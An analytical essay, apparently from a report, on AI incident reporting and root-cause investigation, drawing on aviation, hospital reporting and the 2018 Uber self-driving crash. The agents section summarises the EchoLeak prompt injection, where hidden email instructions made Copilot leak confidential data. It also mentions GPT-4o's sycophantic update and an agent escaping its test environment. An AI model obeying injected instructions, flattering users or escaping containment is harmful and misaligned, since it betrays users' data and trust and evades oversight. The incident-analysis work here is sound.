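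The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, the space agency, which cannot fine or ground anyone. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts may telephone a reporter for more detail. They remove names and other identifying facts before the report enters a public database.

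The reporter also gets limited immunity under the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, which other agencies investigate. The system therefore collects mainly near misses and hazards, which most AI rules leave out.

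All this affects what the reports contain as well as how many there are. A pilot who has nothing to fear can admit to being tired, or explain that the airline's procedure made no sense. NASA's analysts code such things as contributing factors, using a list that includes "company policy", "procedure" and "staffing" alongside "weather" and "aircraft". But the reports are voluntary and unverified, so they can't be used to calculate how often anything happens.

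Wei and Heim say that the main decisions in designing an AI incident reporting system include whether reports go to a regulator or a neutral recipient and whether reporters are anonymous. Aviation's answers may not transfer easily to AI. The FAA's promise of leniency is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI researchers have no such licence and are more likely to fear dismissal, which a regulator cannot waive. Removing names also protects pilots better than researchers. Thousands of crews fly the same routes, but perhaps ten people at a laboratory know about a particular failed test, so their employer can guess who reported it.

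A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a dismissal. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement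 on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies do have information that staff should not pass on, some of it about security. But colleagues deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a worrying result may know little more than the public about what staff were allowed to share. Some of them will probably keep quiet, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Nobody has published a measurement of whether this happened, and it would be hard to measure because the evidence would be reports that people did not file.

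### Why a duty to report is not enough

Making reporting compulsory is one way to fill any gaps that volunteers and companies leave. American hospitals have had such duties for many years. To receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, they must track harm to patients and analyse its causes, and many states also require them to report serious cases.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services tested how well hospital incident reporting worked in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors read the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and identified the cases in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals which of these cases were in their internal reporting systems, and about 14% were.

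Staff seem to have left harm unreported mainly because they did not see it as something to report, rather than out of fear. Hospital administrators gave this explanation for roughly six in ten cases of harm. In a further quarter, staff usually reported events of that kind but had not done so this time. A companion study of the state systems in the same year estimated that 12% of the harm nationally met a state's criteria for compulsory reporting, and that hospitals had reported 1%. Again, the most likely explanation was that hospitals had failed to recognise the events, rather than that they had knowingly broken the law.

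In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found that hospitals had now recorded about half of the harm events. Even if the two figures are comparable and the improvement is real, it led to little learning. Hospitals investigated few of the events they had recorded and made changes after even fewer.

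The hospital results suggest that immunity would solve only part of the problem for AI. It encourages people to report failures they recognize, but it would not prompt a report from a recruiter who does not know that the hiring software is biased, or from an engineer who regards an agent's escape from its test environment as a routine bug. The hospital studies were also possible only because every patient has a medical record that an independent doctor can read. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its conversation log, which belongs to the company. Without a similar outside check, a regulator could not tell how many incidents went unreported.

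### What the forms have room for

Even a candid and well-informed reporter has to fit the event into a form. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields of the AI Incident Database with those of the AIAAIC Repository and found that neither had a field for causes. In the AI Incident Database, information about causes has to go either in the basic record's description or in one of the classification schemes that researchers have since added, which the editors call taxonomies.

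Two of these schemes come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Hoffmann works. The first edition, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, had a field for causes, but it was called "Causative factors within AI system". Of 100 incidents, analysts marked 45 as failures of specification (the system did something its designers did not really want), 35 as failures of robustness (it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs), 16 as failures of assurance (nobody could properly monitor or control it) and 22 as unknown. Some incidents had more than one label. Another field listed the laws under which someone might be liable, which is different from recording that no adequate law existed.

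The second edition concentrates on harm. It counts a harm only if it can be "directly linked to a consequence of the behavior of" an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* cover the sector, the system's autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, among other things, but not causes. Requiring a direct link is a sensible way to decide whether AI was involved, but it also keeps the analyst's attention on the end of the causal chain.

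The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the causes of AI incidents. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor ask experts to infer likely causes from news reports, because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. The experts mark each label as "known" or "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is generalisation failure (68 incidents), in which a system does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. The most common potential failure is a limited dataset (26 incidents).

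All the causes in GMF are technical. An engineer who reads in an article that a car's vision system missed a lorry can reasonably guess why, because such systems fail in familiar ways. No comparable expertise would let a reader of that article guess that a manager had cut the testing budget. GMF could still include "potential" organisational causes, but each label would come close to accusing a named company and would have less evidence behind it than the technical labels do.

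The MIT taxonomies do mention commercial pressure, though not among the causes. The causal taxonomy has three fields, the ones that a program filled in for Angela Lipps's arrest. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents:

- The main cause is "AI" in 699, "human" in 281 and "other" in 8.
- The harm was unintentional in 560, intentional in 416 and "other" in 12.
- The timing is post-deployment in 958, pre-deployment in 22 and "other" in 8.

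The third field, which records when harm arises, could mislead a reader interested in rushed releases. Harm from a badly tested product arises after release, even though the company decided to skip the tests beforehand. A database full of rushed products would therefore also have most of its incidents marked post-deployment, as 97% are in this one.

MIT's list of risk domains includes commercial pressure under the code "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads companies to release unsafe systems. Another code, "governance failure", means oversight that has not kept up. Both belong to the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm. MIT gives incident totals for the five most common of the seven domains. These add up to 948, which leaves at most 40 incidents for the socioeconomic and environmental domain and the human-computer interaction domain combined. The MIT AI Risk Repository's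 *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three incidents in the socioeconomic and environmental domain in any year, and that domain also includes inequality, concentration of power and pollution.

These low counts are weak evidence of how often competition contributes to harm. The totals suggest that each incident is assigned only one domain. If so, a defective product that a company released too early can go under "lack of capability or robustness", which has 253 incidents, or under "competitive dynamics", but not both. MIT explains that a language model classifies the incidents. The model can only use what journalists found out, and a story about a defective product is likely to focus on the defect.

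### The newer forms

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items that any country could use in its reports, seven of them compulsory. The OECD began with 88 items from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and its own monitor. It kept ten items because at least three of the four sources had them, and chose the other 19 to fill gaps. Choosing items because most sources share them tends to carry over whatever the older forms have in common, including the lack of any field about management.

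One compulsory item concerns how the AI system is related to the incident. Its options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error and failure to comply with the law. "Contributing factor" means that the AI contributed to the incident, not that something else contributed to the AI's failure. "Human error" covers operators who lack skills or monitor the system inadequately, but not whoever decided not to train them. "Failure to comply" covers a system that breaks the law, but not harm that happened because no law applied. Reporters can also choose "other" and write anything in the text field.

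Perset and colleagues acknowledge that additional guidelines might be needed to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. It is fair to leave such details out of a form that anybody can fill in, since a member of the public hurt by a product cannot know about its maker's deadlines. But the form also has a box where submitters can state that they work for the developer, and those who do get the same list of causes as everyone else.

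Agarwal and Nene would add a field called "Incident cause(s)", for "root causes or contributing factors", and keep AIAAIC's field for issues, which can include governance. In principle, this is the most open of the forms. But for telecommunications, energy and similar sectors, they also propose a menu of four causes: misconfiguration, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities, and human-related errors such as design flaws. An analyst limited to this menu would have to record a company's decision to halve its maintenance staff as a maintenance error.

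The table below shows where each form could hold a cause outside the machine.

| Form | Organisational cause | Market cause | Regulatory cause | How often filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, basic record | Description only | Description only | Description only | No count |
| CSET, first edition | No cause field outside the system | None | None; lists laws that create liability | Not applicable |
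| CSET, second edition | None in the published charts | None in the published charts | None in the published charts | Not applicable |
| GMF | Comments only | Comments only | Comments only | No count |
| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | "Human", without further detail | "Competitive dynamics" | "Governance failure" | "Human" in 281 of 988; the other two in at most 40 together |
| OECD framework | "Human error" or "other" | "Other" | "Other" | No published data |
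| Agarwal and Nene's schema | "Incident cause(s)" | "Incident cause(s)" | "Incident cause(s)" or "issue(s)" | A proposal, so no data |

A field for commercial pressure would be useful even though it would stay empty for many incidents. Hoffmann found that information about how companies make decisions and govern themselves is "generally not available", and therefore assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence against it. An empty field would show that nobody knows whether commercial pressure played a part, whereas a record with no such field gives the impression that there was nothing to know.

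In some cases the press has already reported the cause. NarxCare scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids, and its maker says that doctors should treat the score as only one piece of information. Hoffmann explains that many doctors give it more weight because a number of states require them to consult the program before prescribing, and in some states the police can look at its data without a warrant. Doctors who are afraid of losing their licences follow the score, and patients in severe pain go without medicine. A magazine journalist had reported this regulatory cause, but the title of the database's entry mentions only that the model allegedly lacked validation and learned from data that might be biased.

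The common forms are not yet settled. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a NIST workshop in May, included "common data fields" among the topics for the agency to take up.

### Where one incident ends

An editor has to decide what a single incident record should cover before anyone can fill it in. Paeth and colleagues identify four kinds of ambiguity that make this decision difficult.

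The timing of an incident can be hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since some families had children taken into care. Editors also have to decide whether to create one record for the whole scandal or one for each family.

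Repeated incidents create a similar choice between separate entries and a combined one. The same flaw in a car model can cause crashes in many places, and the news reports may not contain enough technical detail to distinguish the crashes. The database has separate entries for some Tesla crashes, but also an entry for a federal investigation that covers more than a dozen fatal crashes.

Some harms are visible only in the aggregate. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, although the effect on public life could be serious. The editors accept such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

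Better reporting would not remove all uncertainty. Companies often let customers adapt a model, so even the developer may not know exactly which system was involved. Logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues warn that these problems will leave gaps even in compulsory reports.

In the first three cases, the editor has to choose between a single broad record, which shows the common cause but hides the number of victims, and many narrow records, which preserve the number but are each likely to give only the immediate cause of one event. Neither choice is wrong, and a database could link the two kinds of record. But an analyst who counts entries without knowing which choice the editors made will get a meaningless total.

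Classifying the records adds more noise. Two CSET analysts code each incident independently, and the team repeatedly refined its definitions to bring their answers closer. Some disagreement remained, partly because analysts bring different cultural and personal experience to the work. They were coding harm, which news articles usually describe, and would probably disagree more about pressure from management, which the articles seldom mention. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, analysts had applied the CSET taxonomy to only 214 of more than 750 incidents and GMF to only 188. The team suggests that analysts need not apply GMF to harm without a technical failure. This is reasonable for a technical taxonomy, but it leaves out cases like Starbucks, where a business decision caused the harm.

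### Eleven entries about face matches

Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches are a good test of these records, because the database's founders knew about the problem from the start. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the post that introduced the database, gave a wrongful arrest in 2019 as an example of the failures it should help people avoid. By October 2025, Hoffmann could list eleven entries, and Lipps's arrest has since been added. These are some of the eleven, with the explanation that each title offers:

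| Entry | Place and date in the record | Explanation in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | New Jersey, January 2019 | Arrest "via" facial recognition |
| 439 | Detroit, July 2019 | "Faulty facial recognition" |
| 816 | New Jersey, November 2019 | "Cross-jurisdictional" misidentification by New York police |
| 74 | Detroit, January 2020 | "Faulty" facial recognition |
| 440, 515 and 598 | Louisiana police, November 2022 | "False face match"; "facial recognition error"; "faulty" technology |

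The last three entries have the same date and involve Louisiana police, and two of them describe the victim as a man from Georgia. They look like three records of one arrest, in which case the eleven entries cover at most nine people. One of the other entries is an attempted arrest, so counting entries would overstate the number of arrests.

Ten of the eleven titles describe the match as false or mistaken. Hoffmann files the whole group under AI failure, although her scheme also has a category for failures of human oversight and allows more than one label per incident. A wrong match certainly contributed to most of these cases. But software that looks for the closest faces will sometimes return the wrong person, and that leads to an arrest only if police rely on the match without enough independent evidence. If police in many cities do this, it is a shared practice, and a better algorithm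 would make the arrests rarer without ending the practice.

An editor would have trouble finding a place to record that practice. It could go into the description of every entry, where a reader might notice it, but a search by category would miss it. The database's "variant" label would not work across cities, because it requires the same AI system each time. GMF has no code for it. In the OECD framework, a reporter could choose "overreliance" for each arrest. This would be real progress, since an analyst could then count the cases that involved it, but not learn why so many officers relied too heavily on the software. The officers might have had no written rule or no training, or the vendor might have oversold the product, and each would call for a different remedy.

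If a journalist wrote a story about the general pattern, the editors could also create an entry based on it, called a composite narrative. This would put the practice itself on record. But the arrests it describes would already have their own entries, so anyone who added up the entries would count those arrests twice.

Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and her co-authors found a report of the changes attached to incidents 74 and 529. This was the only response to an incident that they found in the category of government systems with a known developer. They do not list it for incident 439, which is also a Detroit arrest, so someone who opened that record could easily miss that the police had since changed their rules.

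Entry 816 comes closest to the structural hypothesis that Lipps's case suggested. Its title indicates that a match by New York's police led to an arrest in New Jersey, much as West Fargo's match led Fargo's detectives to Lipps. The records have a single field for the deployer. Separate fields for the force that ran the search and the force that acted on it could help show whether divided responsibility is common in these arrests. To find out how many of the arrests crossed a jurisdictional boundary in this way, or how many of the forces had a written rule at the time, a researcher would have to read every article and then contact the police.

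## Tracing one event back to management, regulators and markets

An investigator who can interview staff, demand logs and inspect the equipment can learn things about an accident that no incident form records. Safety researchers have developed several methods for finding causes from this evidence, which differ mainly in how far from the accident the investigator is meant to look. The 2018 Uber crash is a good case for comparing these methods because it led to both a long official inquiry and a series of leaks to journalists.

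At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages.

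The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each new label, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second at that point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

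Early accounts, including the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on, attributed the failure to disabled brakes. The timeline shows that the software also failed to recognise what was in front of the car. The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. That is the proximate cause, and an investigator has to decide which of the causes behind it to examine.

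### Asking "why" five times

The simplest method comes from Toyota, where the engineer Taiichi Ohno taught staff to ask "why" about five times whenever something went wrong. The NTSB's findings supply these answers:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? The operator did not brake.
2. Why not? She was looking at her phone.
3. Why did nobody stop her? She was alone in the car, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the camera that filmed her.
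4. Why was she alone? In autumn 2017, Uber gave one operator the work of two, which allowed it to run more test cars.
5. Why did nobody properly assess the risk of that change? Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager without having experience in safety management.

Five questions have led from a phone to the company's management. Someone who answered the first question with "the software did not brake" would have traced the crash to the way the software tracked objects. Someone who asked why the Volvo's own emergency brakes had not worked would have learned that Uber had switched them off, partly because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. All three chains of causes are true, and Alan Card (2017), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, criticises the method for forcing its users down a single path when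 most accidents have several.

The number five is also arbitrary. A sixth question, about why Uber wanted more cars on the road, would have led to its competitors. The method also does not require evidence that each answer explains the previous one. The fifth answer above assumes that a safety division would have examined the change and objected to it, which is plausible but unproven.

### Layers of defence

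The psychologist James Reason developed a model for tracing several causal paths at once. In it, an organisation has layers of defence against accidents, each with weaknesses, and harm occurs when the weaknesses line up. Some weaknesses are mistakes by the people closest to the event. Others are *latent* conditions that designers and managers created earlier and that may go unnoticed for years.

Uber's test cars could have had five such layers: the self-driving software, the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, the operator, a second operator and supervisors' video checks. By March 2018, Uber had turned off the emergency braking and removed the second operator, and its supervisors seldom did the video checks. If the software failed, only the operator was left to prevent a crash.

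Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's model into a coding scheme for American military aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). An analyst sorts the findings of an investigation into four levels. For Tempe, they might be:

- **Unsafe acts:** the operator broke the company's rule against using a phone.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** she had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. Psychologists call this automation complacency.
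- **Unsafe supervision:** managers rarely checked the videos.
- **Organisational influences:** the unit had no safety division, and it had cut the second operator.

The levels prompt the analyst to look for causes above the operator, and the codes let analysts count similar causes across many accidents. But the highest level in the original scheme is the organisation, so it has no code for a state that let Uber test without reviewing its plans. A later version for railways added a fifth level for outside factors such as regulators and the economy.

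### AcciMap and the drift towards danger

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted investigators to follow causes up to government. In an AcciMap, the analyst places each decision or event on one of several levels and draws arrows from causes to effects. The table below sorts the NTSB's findings by level but leaves out the arrows.

| Level | Findings about Tempe |
|---|---|
| Government | Arizona's governor allowed testing with an operator on board without any application or safety review |
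| Regulators | The federal vehicle safety regulator invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them |
| Company management | Uber cut the second operator and had no safety division |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers switched off the Volvo's brakes and added the one-second pause; supervisors rarely checked videos |
| People and events | The operator watched her phone; the software kept relabelling Herzberg; Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed in front of the car |
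| Equipment and surroundings | The road was dark but had street lights; brick paving on the central strip looked like a footpath; the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away |

By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had sent a safety report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while California alone had given 62 companies permits to test with an operator on board. Arizona had still not changed its rules, so another company could have tested there as Uber had.

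AcciMap has no fixed list of causes, so an analyst can include a detail as specific as the brick paving, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. But two analysts may also draw quite different maps of the same accident. Each arrow on the map needs evidence. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central strip, so an arrow from the paving to her crossing would be a guess.

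In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Rasmussen treats competition and other market conditions as outside pressure on the whole hierarchy rather than as a level within it. He describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, intolerable workload and accidents. Managers push away from the first by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to the third boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that is until someone crosses it.

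Uber's changes fit this description well. The company had a reason for each. It switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because of technical conflicts with its own system, and added the pause to prevent needless hard braking. It cut the second operator after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, which had been that person's task. The NTSB considered this cut more serious because Uber had already given up other safeguards. However, an investigator who knows the outcome could describe almost any series of cuts as drift. Showing that cost or workload drove the changes would require evidence of what managers were thinking at the time. The NTSB has a little of this evidence, since Uber told it that using single operators had let the company increase the number of test vehicles.

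### CAST and the missing feedback

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that system safety arose in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s, when systems became too complex for engineers to analyse accidents as chains of events. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on this tradition to develop an investigation method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Operators control the car, supervisors control the operators, and regulators are supposed to control the company. Each needs feedback about what they control.

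The investigator first draws this structure of control. For each controller, the investigator then asks what that person or body was responsible for, what they did, what they knew, and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or economic pressure.

In Tempe, these questions would turn up several missing signals:

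- The operator got no alert when the software registered an emergency. The alarm came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.
- The supervisors had a camera in every car, but usually looked at the video only after somebody reported a possible violation.
- Arizona's transport department received no application or statement from Uber, because the state did not ask for one when a person was in the car.

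An AcciMap could include the same facts, but CAST requires the analyst to look for them. This helps because a missing signal is easy to overlook when listing events. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly defines an AI system broadly, as the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Under that definition, a missing report to a regulator is a fault in the system itself.

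| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When the analyst stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | A problem and what the people involved know about it | One chain of causes | After about five answers, or at something the group can fix |
| HFACS | The findings of an investigation | Codes on four levels | When every finding has a code; the organisation is the upper limit |
| AcciMap | Findings about events and about decisions at every level | A diagram of linked causes | When the links reach government or the evidence runs out |
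| CAST | The structure of control, and what each controller did and knew | An account of why each control failed, with recommendations | When investigators have answered the questions raised, or cannot answer them |

The NTSB did not follow any of these methods exactly. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB did not include NHTSA in this statement of causes, although it criticised the agency at length and addressed two recommendations to it.

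The NTSB's analysis stops at "safety culture", which it defines as the values, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to safety. This is an odd place to stop, because its evidence for a bad culture at Uber is largely the same set of failures that the culture is supposed to explain. The report does not examine why a company with over 1,000 people working on self-driving cars had not hired anyone to manage the cars' safety.

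### Twenty-four sources of risk

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, drew on sources beyond the NTSB's, using 48 public documents in all: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber or its outside reviewers, and 23 press reports, some based on leaked emails and interviews with staff. Macrae labelled everything in them that seemed relevant to the crash, then repeatedly compared and merged the labels until 24 patterns remained, grouped under five headings.

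*Structural* sources concern how the parts of a system are connected. For example, new software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. Macrae uses the word more narrowly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose structural causes could come under several of the five headings. *Organisational* sources include the cut to one operator and the lack of regulation. *Technological* sources include the software's failure to keep Herzberg's earlier positions. *Epistemic* sources concern what people in the company knew or failed to find out. For example, after one test car drove onto a pavement, reportedly nobody reviewed the incident for several days.

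The *cultural* sources include commercial pressure. In 2016, Uber's then chief executive said that if the company was not among the first with driverless cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". The press reported that the company's driverless-car unit was under threat of closure, was chasing mileage targets and aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later, engineers removed the software's ability to brake in an emergency.

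Macrae gives an example and its sources for each pattern. The table below counts how many of these examples cite the NTSB at all.

| Heading | Patterns | Cite the NTSB | Cite only the press or Uber's own material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 4 | 4 | None |
| Organisational | 5 | 5 | None |
| Technological | 5 | 4 | Immature software that needed frequent human intervention |
| Epistemic | 5 | 3 | Slow review of near misses; reluctance to share safety data |
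| Cultural | 5 | 2 | Mileage targets; fear for the company's survival; discouraging staff from raising concerns |

Eighteen of the 24 examples draw on the NTSB, but the clearest evidence of commercial pressure is in the other six. News reports covered this pressure in more depth than the official investigation did, but they are harder to check because much of their evidence comes from unnamed employees. Former employees who left on bad terms may also remember the company unfairly.

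A news-based database entry could therefore contain much of Macrae's analysis, depending on when an editor wrote it. In the first week, the articles would have covered the operator, the car and perhaps Arizona's light regulation, since journalists had reported in 2016 that Uber took its cars there after a dispute with California. Reports of the mileage targets and the staff's worries came out later in 2018. Fortune (2019) reported the use of a single operator and the lack of a safety division and safety plan in November 2019, about two weeks before the NTSB adopted its final report. An editor who kept adding articles for 20 months would have had at least some evidence under every heading, though most of it would have been in the linked articles.

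Few incidents receive this much attention. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car, and without the NTSB's documents or the leaks, an editor would have had little to add after the first week.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it is based on one case and some of the reporting is disputed. A follow-up, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), applies the same five headings to AI in health care and adds patterns that counter the risks. It is unclear whether the headings help an investigator find causes or only arrange them, since Macrae developed them from the Uber documents and they were bound to fit that crash.

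### Incidents involving AI agents

Self-driving cars have an agency that can take the wreck apart. No equivalent body investigates AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own by browsing the web, running code or using a person's accounts. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan set out what an investigator of such a program should look for. They sort causes into three groups:

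- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, its standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and his co-authors do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

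The third group is closest to the incident, and the other two help explain it. To tell the possible causes apart, investigators need three kinds of information. The first is activity logs, which record the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. The second is system documentation, including a history of changes to the model, and investigators may need access to the system to re-create the event. The last is information about what each tool allowed the agent to do. Incident reports would contain the less sensitive information, and developers would keep the rest in case an investigator asked for it.

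One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. The two failures would need different fixes, and the reasoning logs might show which one occurred. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, as Ezell and his co-authors acknowledge. Developers also delete logs after a time. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when the paper was written.

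The framework's detailed list of factors includes nothing about management, regulation or competition, although Ezell and his co-authors describe HFACS, including its organisational level, and say that they also see incidents as the end of a chain that starts with organisational practices. If we applied the list to the Tempe crash, we would classify the changing labels as errors of understanding and the lost tracking history as a system factor, but we would have no category for the decision to cut the second operator.

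The same gap affects one of the framework's own examples. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and the framework attributes this to changes in training. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, and that the company went ahead because users in a trial had liked it. An investigator with every log and version of the model could still miss that decision unless they also asked for records of the launch meeting.

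Ezell and his co-authors say that their list is not exhaustive, and an organisational category would be easy to add. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have failed to learn from earlier disasters and should treat social and organisational dynamics as "first-order engineering concerns". If that is right, the list of evidence should include the minutes of launch meetings as well as the change log.

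### Is there a root cause to find?

All this assumes that tracing an accident backwards leads to its real causes, which the physician Richard Cook partly disputed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short list of observations. Cook argued that a complex system always contains many small faults, with defences against each, and that an accident happens only when several faults combine. He therefore considered it "fundamentally wrong" to call one fault the root cause, and thought people do so because they want something specific to blame.

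The Tempe crash supports the first part of this. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and so would the Volvo's own automatic braking system. Uber also simulated the event with its software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. At least three separate measures could have saved Herzberg, and no fact about the crash makes the lack of any one of them the root cause.

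But Cook's argument counts against the idea of a single root cause more than against looking for root causes. If a root cause is any condition whose correction would prevent similar events, an accident can have several, and investigators can choose among them by how many future accidents correcting each one would prevent. A rule about phones helps with distracted operators, while a competent safety department might also catch problems that nobody has thought of yet, although we can't tell how often from the Tempe crash alone.

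A second difficulty is that investigators may find only what they look for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which kinds of factors matter, and the researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds will reflect these assumptions. They did not have teams investigate the same accident with different methods, so their study provides direct evidence of where investigators are told to look but only indirect evidence of what they find.

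The Uber crash comes close to providing the missing comparison. The NTSB, which looks for problems that transport companies and regulators can correct, found a bad safety culture and weak oversight. Macrae, who drew on sociological theories of disaster, found fear for the company's survival. An investigator using the agent framework would have found errors of understanding. These findings don't contradict each other, and Macrae had more documents, so method alone can't explain the difference. Still, an investigator whose form lists only technical causes will probably report a technical cause, and one who expects commercial pressure will usually find evidence of it.

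Hindsight also makes events seem more predictable than they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Uber report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. A manager looking at that record might well have thought the arrangement was safe.

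The best protection against hindsight bias is to use only what people knew beforehand. Part of Landsberg's argument still holds under this restriction. Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to expect this, but it had not designed its software to do the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, despite checking only occasionally. A few days before the crash, according to the press reports that Macrae used, a manager recommended that staff "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

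### A test for organisational causes

Investigators can guard against some of these errors by applying a counterfactual test to each proposed cause. They name a condition that people could have changed given what they knew at the time, then ask whether changing it alone would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. The answer should rest on evidence besides the accident itself.

The same test can be applied to the NTSB's finding that Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber knew it had done so. Leaving the emergency braking on would not have been simple, because its radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other and the car had no rule for conflicting brake commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed on rules with Volvo, and both systems were working together when testing resumed nine months later. Uber could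 have done this before the crash if it had been willing to delay its tests.

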